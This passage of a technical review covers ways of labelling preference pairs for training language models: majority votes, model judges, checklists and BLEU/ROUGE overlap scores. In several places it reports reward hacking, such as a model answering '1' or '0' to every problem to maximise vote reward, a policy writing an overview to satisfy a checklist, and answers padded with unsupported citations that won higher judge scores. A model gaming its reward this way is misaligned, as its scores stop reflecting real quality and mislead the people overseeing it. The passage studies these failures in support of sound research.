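Repeated training can then amplify the error, because each update makes the majority answer more common and the next vote more lopsided. The clearest collapses come from reinforcement learning with the vote as the reward. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its reward rose nearly to the maximum while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer really is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. By that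 stage the model answered 0 to every question, so its responses all agreed and earned full reward.

Results from reinforcement learning may make majority votes look safer for preference pairs than they are. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that early in majority-vote training, about 95% of the rewards were correct, although only about 70% of the majority answers were. The rewards were more accurate because even when the majority answer is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. But a preference pair takes its chosen response from the majority, so when the majority is wrong, the chosen response is wrong too. If the right answer is rare, it may well be the rejected one. Even in reinforcement learning, the share of correct rewards fell to about 80% as the responses became more alike.

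One remedy is to skip questions with split votes, as Prasad and colleagues did with their threshold. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies a similar rule to GRPO, where split votes do more damage. If a share f of the responses matches the majority answer, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). That is 0.5 when 80% agree and 3 when only 10% do, so the least trustworthy labels have the strongest effect on each response. The vote-weighted loss of Prasad and colleagues gives those labels less weight instead. Wang and colleagues also made DPO more cautious on prompts with split votes, and their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. All of these measures reduce errors from unlucky samples, but they don't help when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

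Catching an error that most of the answers share requires evidence other than the vote. Pan and colleagues had the same model check the reasoning behind its majority answer, and they dropped the question if most of the checks were negative. At the same time, they trained the model to check, using majority answers as examples of correct work and the rarest answers as examples of incorrect work. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% during training. Across three models, first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with votes alone, and 4.7 to 5.9 points higher when the model could also revise its answer. The method works surprisingly well given that the checker learns from the votes it is supposed to correct, but it may not work for a model whose majority answer is usually wrong.

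The question of when training without keys succeeds is unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). But a developer with keys for only some problems doesn't need to settle it. Prasad and colleagues used exact match on problems with a key and votes on additional problems without one, and reached 66.6% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% using only the problems with keys.

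## What do pairs graded by another model teach?

Answer keys and majority votes need a short final answer to compare. A cover letter or a summary has none, so developers usually have another model grade the responses, then build pairs from the grades. The policy learns whatever separates the high-graded responses from the low-graded ones. Developers hope this is accuracy and usefulness, but it can also be length, tone or the number of citations.

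### Reward models and judges

A reward model and a judge can both score a response. A reward model reads the prompt and the response and outputs a number without writing any text. Its training on comparisons determines what the score measures, so a developer who wants to measure something else needs a different reward model. A judge works from written instructions, so the developer can ask it to grade only factual accuracy, give it a reference answer or change the scale. The judge can also write out its reasoning before the grade.

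That flexibility takes computing time. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to write better essays that were also easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written. The model wrote 25,000 essays in about 40 minutes, but scoring them took about nine hours, mostly because of the 20-billion-parameter judge.

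The responses may come from the policy itself or from other models. *DCRM* (2025) describes a way to skip grading when the responses come from different models, by assuming that the stronger model always wrote the better one. But when the stronger model makes a mistake that the weaker one avoids, the wrong response is labeled as chosen.

### One response at a time, or two together

A judge model can score each response separately (pointwise grading) or pick the better of two (pairwise grading). Scoring five responses pointwise takes five calls, and the developer can use the scores to set a minimum quality or a minimum margin. Comparing all five with each other takes ten calls, or twenty if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and gives no measure of absolute quality. However, a direct comparison can separate two responses that would get the same score.

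The two methods often disagree, even with the same judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran eight existing models in both modes and found consistent results in only 46% to 61% of cases. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge partly for consistency, which raised its consistency from 60.6% to 65.5%. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found fewer conflicts, in 23.3% of pairs, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. That figure includes pairs where the two responses had equal scores but the comparison picked a winner, so part of it comes from the coarse scale rather than reversed verdicts.

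Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a pipeline that needs the best and worst responses can't pick either. In the same *TrustJudge* experiments, 15.2% of small sets of responses contained either a cycle like this or inconsistent ties. Pointwise scores always produce a ranking, which makes them convenient for DPO, but the ranking may contain ties.

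### Breaking ties with the judge's probabilities

Model judges usually give whole-number scores, so on a five-point scale several responses to one prompt will often tie. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports such ties in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset scored by GPT-4. In some of its pairs, the chosen and rejected responses have equal scores, so the preference is arbitrary, but DPO trains on it as if it were real.

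One remedy uses the probabilities behind the score. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. At the point where the judge is about to give its score, the developer can read off the probability of each possible score and take the average. Saito and colleagues did this for essay scores from 0 to 9, following a 2023 method called G-Eval:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{v=0}^{9} v \, P(v), \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v'=0}^{9} e^{\ell_{v'}}}$$

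Here ℓ_v is the judge's log-probability for the score v, and the division makes the ten probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the judge gives one essay a 20% chance of a 6, 70% of a 7 and 10% of an 8, and another essay 5%, 60% and 35%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 6.9 and 7.3.

A judge that reasons before grading needs an extra step, because the probabilities should reflect its reasoning. Saito and colleagues let their judge, gpt-oss-20b, write its reasoning and stopped it there. They then added "Score: " followed by each of the ten digits in turn, and read each digit's log-probability. The judge failed to finish its reasoning for only 3 of the 25,000 essays.

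They consider the extra variation between scores necessary for DPO, since five essays by the same model can easily all get a 6 or a 7. When they labelled pairs with the judge alone, the model's average essay score rose by about 0.8 from 6.77. But the same judge also scored the test essays, so we can't tell from the gain whether a human examiner would have noticed an improvement.

*TrustJudge* combines expected scores with a finer scale. The judge scores out of 100, and the method converts the average back to the original five-point scale. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Developers who can't see a judge's probabilities can ask for the score many times and average the results, which is slower. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists the same two options for comparisons, using the judge's probabilities or averaging repeated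 verdicts to get a probability that one response is better. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward model's scores to such a probability.

A finer score isn't necessarily more accurate. If two essays score 6.91 and 6.93, their order may be noise. *TrustJudge* recommends treating very small differences as ties, and a developer building training pairs would probably do best to drop those pairs.

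### LLM-jp-4: four responses and one judge

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, trained two Japanese language models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and used DPO as the last stage. They mostly reused prompts from the preceding fine-tuning stage, and each fine-tuned model wrote four responses per prompt. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, which included correctness, relevance and depth, and scored responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5.

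The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring one the rejected one. If several responses tied for the highest score, the team drew one at random, and if several tied for the lowest, it drew up to two and made a pair with each. Three filters followed:

- The best response had to score above 6 for helpfulness, or above 3 for safety.
- It had to lead the worst by at least 2 points for helpfulness, or 1 for safety.
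- Neither final answer could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other, counted in tokens.

For example, if four responses score 9, 9, 6 and 6 for helpfulness, one of the 9s is paired with each 6. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 8 give no pairs because the gap is too small, and scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 give none because the best response isn't good enough.

The length filter would drop the ambiguous pair from the treaty example, because the wrong answer was four times as long as "Paris, 1951". It would keep the pair in which the right answer has ten words and the wrong one has eight. But the filter can't remove a consistent bias towards longer responses, because every chosen response could be 1.4 times as long as the rejected one and still pass.

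The procedure gave 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. As with exact match, better responses seem to leave fewer usable prompts. On a set of Japanese mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 pairs with short reasoning, 1,200 with medium and 478 with long. The larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324 at the same three lengths.

It's unclear how much the pairs helped, because Liu and colleagues compared the finished models with older and rival models, but not with their own models just before DPO. The choice of judge is also a little awkward. gpt-oss-120b had written most of the responses used for fine-tuning, so all four candidates came from a model trained to imitate the judge. If the judge prefers its own style, that would raise all four scores and mostly cancel out, but it could still favour the candidate that imitates it most closely.

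### FinRegQA-EU: three judges and an official answer

*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used stricter filters on a harder subject, European financial regulation. Two EU regulators publish questions from the firms they supervise, along with official answers. Two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.3 and Apertus, answered each question. Three judges from other model families (Gemma, Qwen and GLM) then compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and citation quality. Each judge's overall score was the average of these four scores.

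| Requirement | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 2,134 |
| All three judges score the same answer higher | 858 |
| At least one judge also puts it ahead by 1.5 points or more | 359 |

The judges agreed on 40% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected if each had picked one of the two answers at random. The filter therefore removed many pairs whose order depended on the choice of judge. Agreement also varied by criterion. Rakhmasari and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.68 and 0.78 for each pair of judges on accuracy, but only 0.01 between Qwen and GLM on citation quality.

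In the 359 remaining pairs, the chosen answers led most on accuracy, by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 on staying on topic. But Llama wrote 286 of the chosen answers, so the pairs also contrast its writing style with that of Apertus, and a policy can learn this difference in style without learning any law. The team then deliberately made the rejected answers worse, for example by replacing the cited law with a wrong one or adding an invented citation.

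The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After the model was trained, the three judges scored its answers to 100 new questions. A program also compared the laws and articles it cited with those in the official answers, using an F1 score calculated as for word overlap but with citations in place of words.

| Model | Judges' score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
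| Before training | 1.96 | 0.245 | – | – |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.1 | 300 |
| After DPO | 2.09 | 0.229 | 1.6 | 237 |

DPO raised the judges' score a little but raised accuracy by only 0.03 points, even though the paired answers differed most in accuracy. There were few pairs, and the policy had written none of the answers. As Rakhmasari and colleagues note, DPO learns little from rejected answers that the policy would never write.

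The fine-tuned model wrote long answers full of citations, most of them unsupported. As a result, it got the lowest citation F1 but the highest average score from the three judges, even though all of them had the official answer to compare with. Using several judges removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share.

### Order, style and the judge's own text

Pairwise judges can favour a response because of its position. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdict changes. This prevents position from deciding the winner but produces many ties, which caused most of the contradictions in the *TrustJudge* experiments. *TrustJudge* instead adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.60 probability of being better and B 0.30 when A comes first, but A 0.35 and B 0.55 when B comes first. The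 usual remedy records a tie. The totals are 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, so A wins under the new method.

With totals like these, the share of contradictory sets fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with verdicts that people had checked also rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the judge, which suggests that the judges weren't just repeating the same mistakes more consistently. Pointwise grading avoids the problem because there is no order, which is one reason Rakhmasari and colleagues used it. They acknowledge that pointwise judges are easier to fool with responses written to get a high score.

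Style is harder to deal with because it affects both kinds of grading. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) had four judges compare models' responses with a baseline and give separate verdicts on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness. Across models, the overall verdict had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, since a judge that rates a response highly for other reasons may also rate its style highly. The team therefore altered one model's responses and had a judge score them again.

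| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the factual change affected one statement and the sarcasm affected the whole text. Still, in a preference pair, a polished response with a serious mistake could easily beat a correct but curt one. The judges in that work are now old, but the *FinRegQA-EU* results show that newer judges can have a similar weakness, because citations can make an answer look well supported when it isn't.

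Developers have tried several ways to reduce the influence of style and length on grading. Liu and colleagues told their judge to ignore differences in the length of the reasoning and also filtered pairs by the length of the final answer, but they did not measure the effect of either step. Rakhmasari and colleagues used a program to check the citations, which exposed the problem, but this method works only for things a program can check.

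To train the judge itself, Yang and colleagues changed the order, length or formatting of responses without changing their meaning, then used DPO to teach the judge to prefer verdicts that those changes did not affect. Together with two other training stages, this raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement reached 75.7% without the DPO stage, so that stage contributed about one point.

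Judges may also give higher scores to their own text or to text from related models. This bias matters most when the two candidates come from different models and only one is related to the judge. Rakhmasari and colleagues cited earlier evidence of the bias and chose judges unrelated to either of their answering models. They did not test a related judge, so it's unclear how much the precaution helped.

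### Checklists

When a judge model gives one overall score, it has to weight each quality, and the experiments on style suggest that it does this badly. Asking about each requirement separately leaves less of this weighting to the judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used this approach to build DPO pairs from real conversations with chatbots.

For each prompt, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used responses of varying quality to write yes-or-no requirements based on the ways they could fail, and gave each requirement a weight from 0 to 100. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses. The large model scored each response on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the pipeline averaged those scores to reduce noise. When a program could check a requirement, such as how often a letter appears, the program's result counted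 for half of the requirement's score.

The pipeline used the weighted average of scores across requirements to pick the chosen response in each pair. It kept only the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on at least one requirement, so it could keep a pair because one response clearly failed a single requirement, even if the weighted averages were close.

The same work labelled pairs with two reward models and with the large Qwen model, which judged responses in two ways without a checklist. One Qwen judge averaged scores on four fixed criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the other gave a single overall score, also averaged over 25 attempts. The table shows results on two tests of how well a model follows detailed instructions. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, and its loose version allows small formatting differences.

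| Source of the labels | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 75.0% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Checklists | 77.3% | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.8% | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 75.8% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| Judge with four fixed criteria | 71.5% | 69.1% | 80.0% |
| Judge with one overall score | 73.0% | 68.9% | 76.1% |

The last row is the best comparison because it uses the same judge and nearly the same instructions. When the judge graded without a checklist, training on its labels made the policy worse on all three measures. With a checklist, the policy improved, though barely on the strict version of IFEval. The programmatic checks and the rule for keeping pairs may each explain part of the difference.

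The title is too strong, because pairs from the Skywork reward model beat pairs from checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat. A reward model's leaderboard rank was also a poor predictor of how well its pairs worked for training. Skywork ranked fourth and ArmoRM twenty-fourth on RewardBench, a test of reward models, yet ArmoRM's pairs gave better results on InFoBench and on strict IFEval.

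A policy can exploit a checklist too. In early experiments, the model sometimes satisfied the checklist by writing an overview of the response it should have given. The remedy was to add one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight: the response must address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

Checklists also reduce ties by allowing more distinct scores. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), the judge looks for flaws under each item, then picks one of five labels from "very poor" to "excellent", which count as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. Averaging five items raises the number of possible scores from five to 21.

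### Small judges and missing reference answers

Small judges take little compute to run, but they can do worse than random guessing when they have no reference answer or list of criteria. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters pick the best of four responses without either aid. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models averaged 17% when they scored responses one at a time, 20% when they compared pairs and 21% when they ranked all four.

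Results below chance suggest that something other than poor judgment contributed. Qwen3-8B, for example, found the best of four mathematics responses 36% of the time when it scored each one separately, but only 4% of the time when it ranked them all together. Ties for the top score may explain some of the below-chance results. The models also had only 512 tokens to answer, and some may have reached that limit before finishing.

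When Qwen3 models scored responses separately, their accuracy rose with size, from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24% at 1.7 billion, 30% at 4 billion and 32% at 8 billion. The Llama models showed no such improvement between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

Among larger models, size is a poor predictor of how often a judge agrees with people. On the human verdicts used by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B agreed with people 70% of the time, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B 73%, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, only 65%. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge reached 77%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but it seems worth checking a judge on the task at hand before paying for a bigger one.

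Wang and colleagues proposed having a small model guess the prompt from a response instead of grading the response. The score is the word-level F1 between the guess and the real prompt, so a response that strays from the question scores low. This method raised the average success rate to 34.5%, and to 59.6% on a subset that tests whether responses stay on topic. Their training experiments used the score with GRPO, not to label preference pairs.

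The method was right only 27.9% of the time on factual accuracy, barely better than guessing. The question can be as easy to infer from a wrong answer as from a right one. For example, "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1957" suggests the same prompt even if the year is wrong.

Ordinary judges have a similar problem when they have no reference answer, because they can catch a factual mistake only if they know the fact or can work it out. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Llama-3.3's answers to questions put to the banking regulator scored 4.6 out of 5 for staying on topic but only 2.4 for accuracy against the official answers. Many of Llama's answers would probably look good to a judge that had neither the official answers nor detailed knowledge of the law.

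Training results support this. In the mathematics experiments of Prasad and colleagues, a reward model's labels worked much less well than the answer key. A developer who has reference answers should therefore give them to the judge, whose task then resembles that of the model-based verifiers used for mathematics. This helps only with what the reference covers. If the official answer cites one article and a response adds four others, the judge can't use the official answer to confirm or refute those four.

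## Can word overlap with a reference pick the better answer?

A developer with reference answers can skip the judge and count the words that each response shares with the reference. This takes very little compute, but researchers distrusted it for years because models trained on overlap scores wrote bad text. More recent results are surprisingly good. Overlap seems to work when the reference is strong and the responses differ in many words, and it fails when a single word makes an answer right or wrong.

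### BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers developed it to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram that the response repeats counts only as often as the reference contains it, so writing "the" ten times earns little. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

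$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the response and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a response could get a perfect score by copying only four consecutive words of the reference. The penalty multiplies the score of a response half as long as the reference by 0.37. Long responses get no separate penalty, but their extra words usually lower the precisions. If there are several references, BLEU counts n-grams that match any of them, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the response.

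ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries, which Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE*. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and two-word sequences. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, precision is L/c, recall is L/r, and their harmonic mean is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{c + r}$$

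Suppose the reference is "The committee found the evidence insufficient."

| Response | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The committee found the evidence sufficient." | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| "The panel thought the proof was inadequate." | 0 | 0.31 |

The first response has the opposite meaning but scores far higher. Neither metric gives credit for synonyms or extra weight to a word that reverses the meaning. BLEU checks word order only within stretches of up to four words, while ROUGE-L checks it across the whole text, regardless of how far apart the matching words are.

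The second response gets a BLEU score of 0 because none of its two-word sequences match, and one zero makes the product zero. This rarely matters when BLEU pools the counts from a large test set, as its developers intended. For single responses, implementations usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers.

### Why training on overlap fell from favour

Researchers have tuned translation systems directly on scores such as BLEU since the early 2000s. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards for reinforcement learning of neural networks, because these were also the test metrics. Training on a metric tends to raise the score, but people may not like the text any better.

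*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares three networks that summarise news articles. One was trained to predict human summaries, one to maximise ROUGE-L, and one to do both. Five people then rated each network's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human summaries | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
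| ROUGE-L reward | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the highest ROUGE-L wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a motor race began with two good sentences, then turned into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary still scored higher than the other two networks' summaries of the same article. Training on both objectives fixed the problem, probably because predicting human text kept the sentences complete. The extra likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO works in a similar way.

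Two years later, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reported the same pattern. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE but lowered scores based on question answering, and the summaries often began well but then drifted into meaningless text.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) helps explain why a metric that seemed adequate for evaluation could do so badly in training. ROUGE correlates well with human judgment when it is used to compare whole systems, because its errors partly average out over many summaries. But on 2,500 individual human-rated summaries, its scores hardly distinguished the good ones from the rest. The second result is more relevant to preference pairs, which compare two individual responses.

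Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested ROUGE against human choices between pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from models trained to imitate human summaries, ROUGE picked the one people preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from a better model, trained on human feedback, ROUGE was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their reward model picked the preferred summary in 62% of those pairs. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so no signal could have come close to 100%.

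"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. Many pipelines pick the chosen response for DPO the same way. As the number of samples grew, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked early and then declined. With reward models, quality peaked later and at a much higher level. No model was trained on ROUGE in this test, so the weaker results came from using ROUGE to select summaries.

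The references were part of the problem. People preferred the summaries of even the smaller feedback-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written references 61% of the time. A response that improves on its reference has to differ from it, and overlap scores penalise that difference. The references for news articles were worse. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which people strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

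### BLEUBERI: BLEU against human choices

By 2025, developers could get much better references by asking a strong language model to write them. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such references were enough to make BLEU useful for general instructions. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see responses from two models and vote for the better one. They dropped ties and very short or very long texts, and had several models write a reference answer to each prompt. They then removed prompts that some model refused to answer, which left 889. For each prompt, they counted the response with the higher BLEU score as the predicted winner.

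| Way of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, references by five strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper reports two different figures for the largest reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the section that describes the test. With 889 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references comes close to a good reward model either way. BLEU also clearly beats the length rule, so it isn't just rewarding longer answers.

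Reference quality matters a lot. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, so going from one strong reference to five added at most about two points. A reference by a very weak model did worse than always picking the longer response.

Agreement also tended to be lower when the references and responses differed more in length, with a correlation of −0.78 across the reference models. Gemini's references averaged 4.5 times the length of the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and gave lower agreement even though Gemini was one of the strongest models. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the useful ones.

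The brevity penalty may also contribute. With a 450-word reference, it multiplies the score of a 120-word response by 0.064 and that of a 100-word response by 0.030, so being 20% longer more than doubles the score. With a 160-word reference, the same difference raises the score by only about 30%. BLEU therefore behaves much like the length rule when the reference is too long.

BLEU can reflect useful differences between responses because a good reference contains the right facts in the right format. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the higher BLEU score matched the reference in giving 6.1 billion and in how it labelled the two languages. Another user asked for a verdict on some financial advice as a JSON object. Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. Its BLEU score was 8.7, compared with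 2.7 for the other.

The team then compared BLEU with the reward models on 18,219 prompts from the same dataset, using Claude's references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Like the rule-based verifiers discussed earlier, BLEU has trouble with equivalent formulas that look different, and it has no rules for normalising them. The way it splits text into words may also work badly for equations and for languages that don't put spaces between words.

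### BLEUBERI: training with BLEU as the reward

The training experiments used GRPO rather than DPO, with BLEU as the reward. They involved no preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about pairs labelled by BLEU.

The team started from 50,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. The dataset included references, 45% written by people and the rest generated by language models. The policy generated eight responses per prompt. For comparison, the team also trained the same models with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, and with ordinary fine-tuning on the references. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

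| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

(The Llama model had already gone through basic fine-tuning on the 50,000 prompts, because it could barely handle chat prompts without it.)

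BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama, but clearly worse on the smaller Qwen model. Other researchers had found that random rewards could improve some Qwen models at mathematics. In this experiment, random rewards did little or made the model worse, so the gains with BLEU came from the BLEU scores.

In the last row, fine-tuning on the references for the same number of steps beat GRPO with BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods are hard to compare fairly. Still, anyone with references good enough for BLEU should probably try fine-tuning on them first.

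The choice of prompts also made a big difference. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model reached 45.3 when trained on the prompts where its BLEU score was lowest, 40.7 on random prompts, and 33.4 on the prompts where its score was highest, which was slightly worse than no training. Prompt choice mattered much less with the reward model.

The choice of references affected training more than the agreement test would suggest. In the smaller runs, the dataset's own references gave an average of 45.3, and references from five sources together gave 44.2. Claude's gave 42.4, and Gemini's gave 34.6, almost the same as no training. Yet Gemini's references had matched users' votes 69.5% of the time, well above the length rule. Length is probably the cause again. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it often couldn't reach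 the length that BLEU rewarded. Across five reference models, agreement with users had a correlation of only 0.34 with training results. This is weak evidence of a relationship, so a developer can't safely choose references by the agreement test alone.

Training on BLEU didn't damage creative writing in these experiments, even though good answers vary most there. On the creative tasks in one of the tests, the larger Qwen model's score rose from 51.3 to 66.7 after training with BLEU, and to 67.2 after training with the reward model instead.

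### Facts and human ratings

Chang and colleagues also checked the factual claims in the responses of the larger Qwen model. A program split each response into claims and searched the web for support. The score depends on the share of claims that had support and on whether the response contained enough supported claims.

| Test | One pass of fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
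| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU did best on two tests and tied on the third, and the share of supported claims was higher with BLEU than with the reward model on all three. This makes sense if the references are accurate, because a response that repeats their names and numbers gets more matches, while the reward model had no reference to compare with.

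However, the score doesn't measure whether a response answers the question. When asked how old the world's oldest living person was, the BLEU-trained model gave a wrong birth date and wrongly described the woman as still alive in October 2023. Most of its claims still counted as supported because it added safe ones, such as that she lived through World War I.

In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with the reward model. They didn't know which was which and hadn't seen any of the models' output before. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second person preferred the other model's response in 47.5% of cases. In the 63 cases where both had a clear preference, their agreement was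 only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evaluation gives no sign of the garbled text that ROUGE training produced in 2017, but it can't show that the two models are equally good.

Chang and colleagues credit the improvement since then to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The stronger starting models may matter most. A modern language model already writes fluent sentences, so the score only has to rank fluent responses. The small networks of 2017 were still learning to write, and ROUGE-L gave them little reward for finishing a sentence.

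### DPO pairs labelled by ROUGE-L

The closest evidence on preference pairs comes from Saito and colleagues, whose judge-graded essays appeared in the previous section. They used ROUGE-L instead of a judge for two other tasks, writing long answers to Reddit questions and summarising groups of news articles. Llama-3-8B wrote five responses to each of 5,000 prompts per task. They scored each response by giving equal weight to its ROUGE-L and to a detector's confidence that it was machine-written. They then paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

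After DPO, ROUGE-L rose from 22.9 to 25.8 on the questions and from 26.5 to 28.0 on the summaries, and the text became easier to detect. The largest gain from labelling pairs by ROUGE-L alone was 3.1 points. Most of the improvement came within the first few thousand examples. So DPO can learn what ROUGE-L rewards, even from pairs of responses by the same model.

It is less certain that the answers got better, because the main test used the same metric as the labels. Saito and colleagues therefore rescored the answers with BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts on more than exact word matches. They found small improvements on both tasks, but did not have people rate the answers.

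A judge graded the essays, so they provide an outside check. Llama-3's average essay score was 6.77 before training, 6.64 after training on the Reddit questions and 6.44 after training on the news summaries. For the larger Qwen3-14B, training on the summaries lowered the average score from 7.86 to 7.44, a statistically significant drop. Pairs labelled by ROUGE-L evidently didn't teach these models to write better in general, though the detector's part in the labels may explain some of the decline, and writing summaries is poor practice for writing essays.

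### When overlap is enough

The difference between 74% agreement in Chatbot Arena and 50–57% on Reddit summaries probably comes from both the references and the responses. The Arena references came from strong models, while the Reddit references were often worse than the summaries they were compared with. The Arena responses also came from two different models, so one was often plainly better. Summaries by similar models differ less, so small differences in overlap mostly reflect wording.

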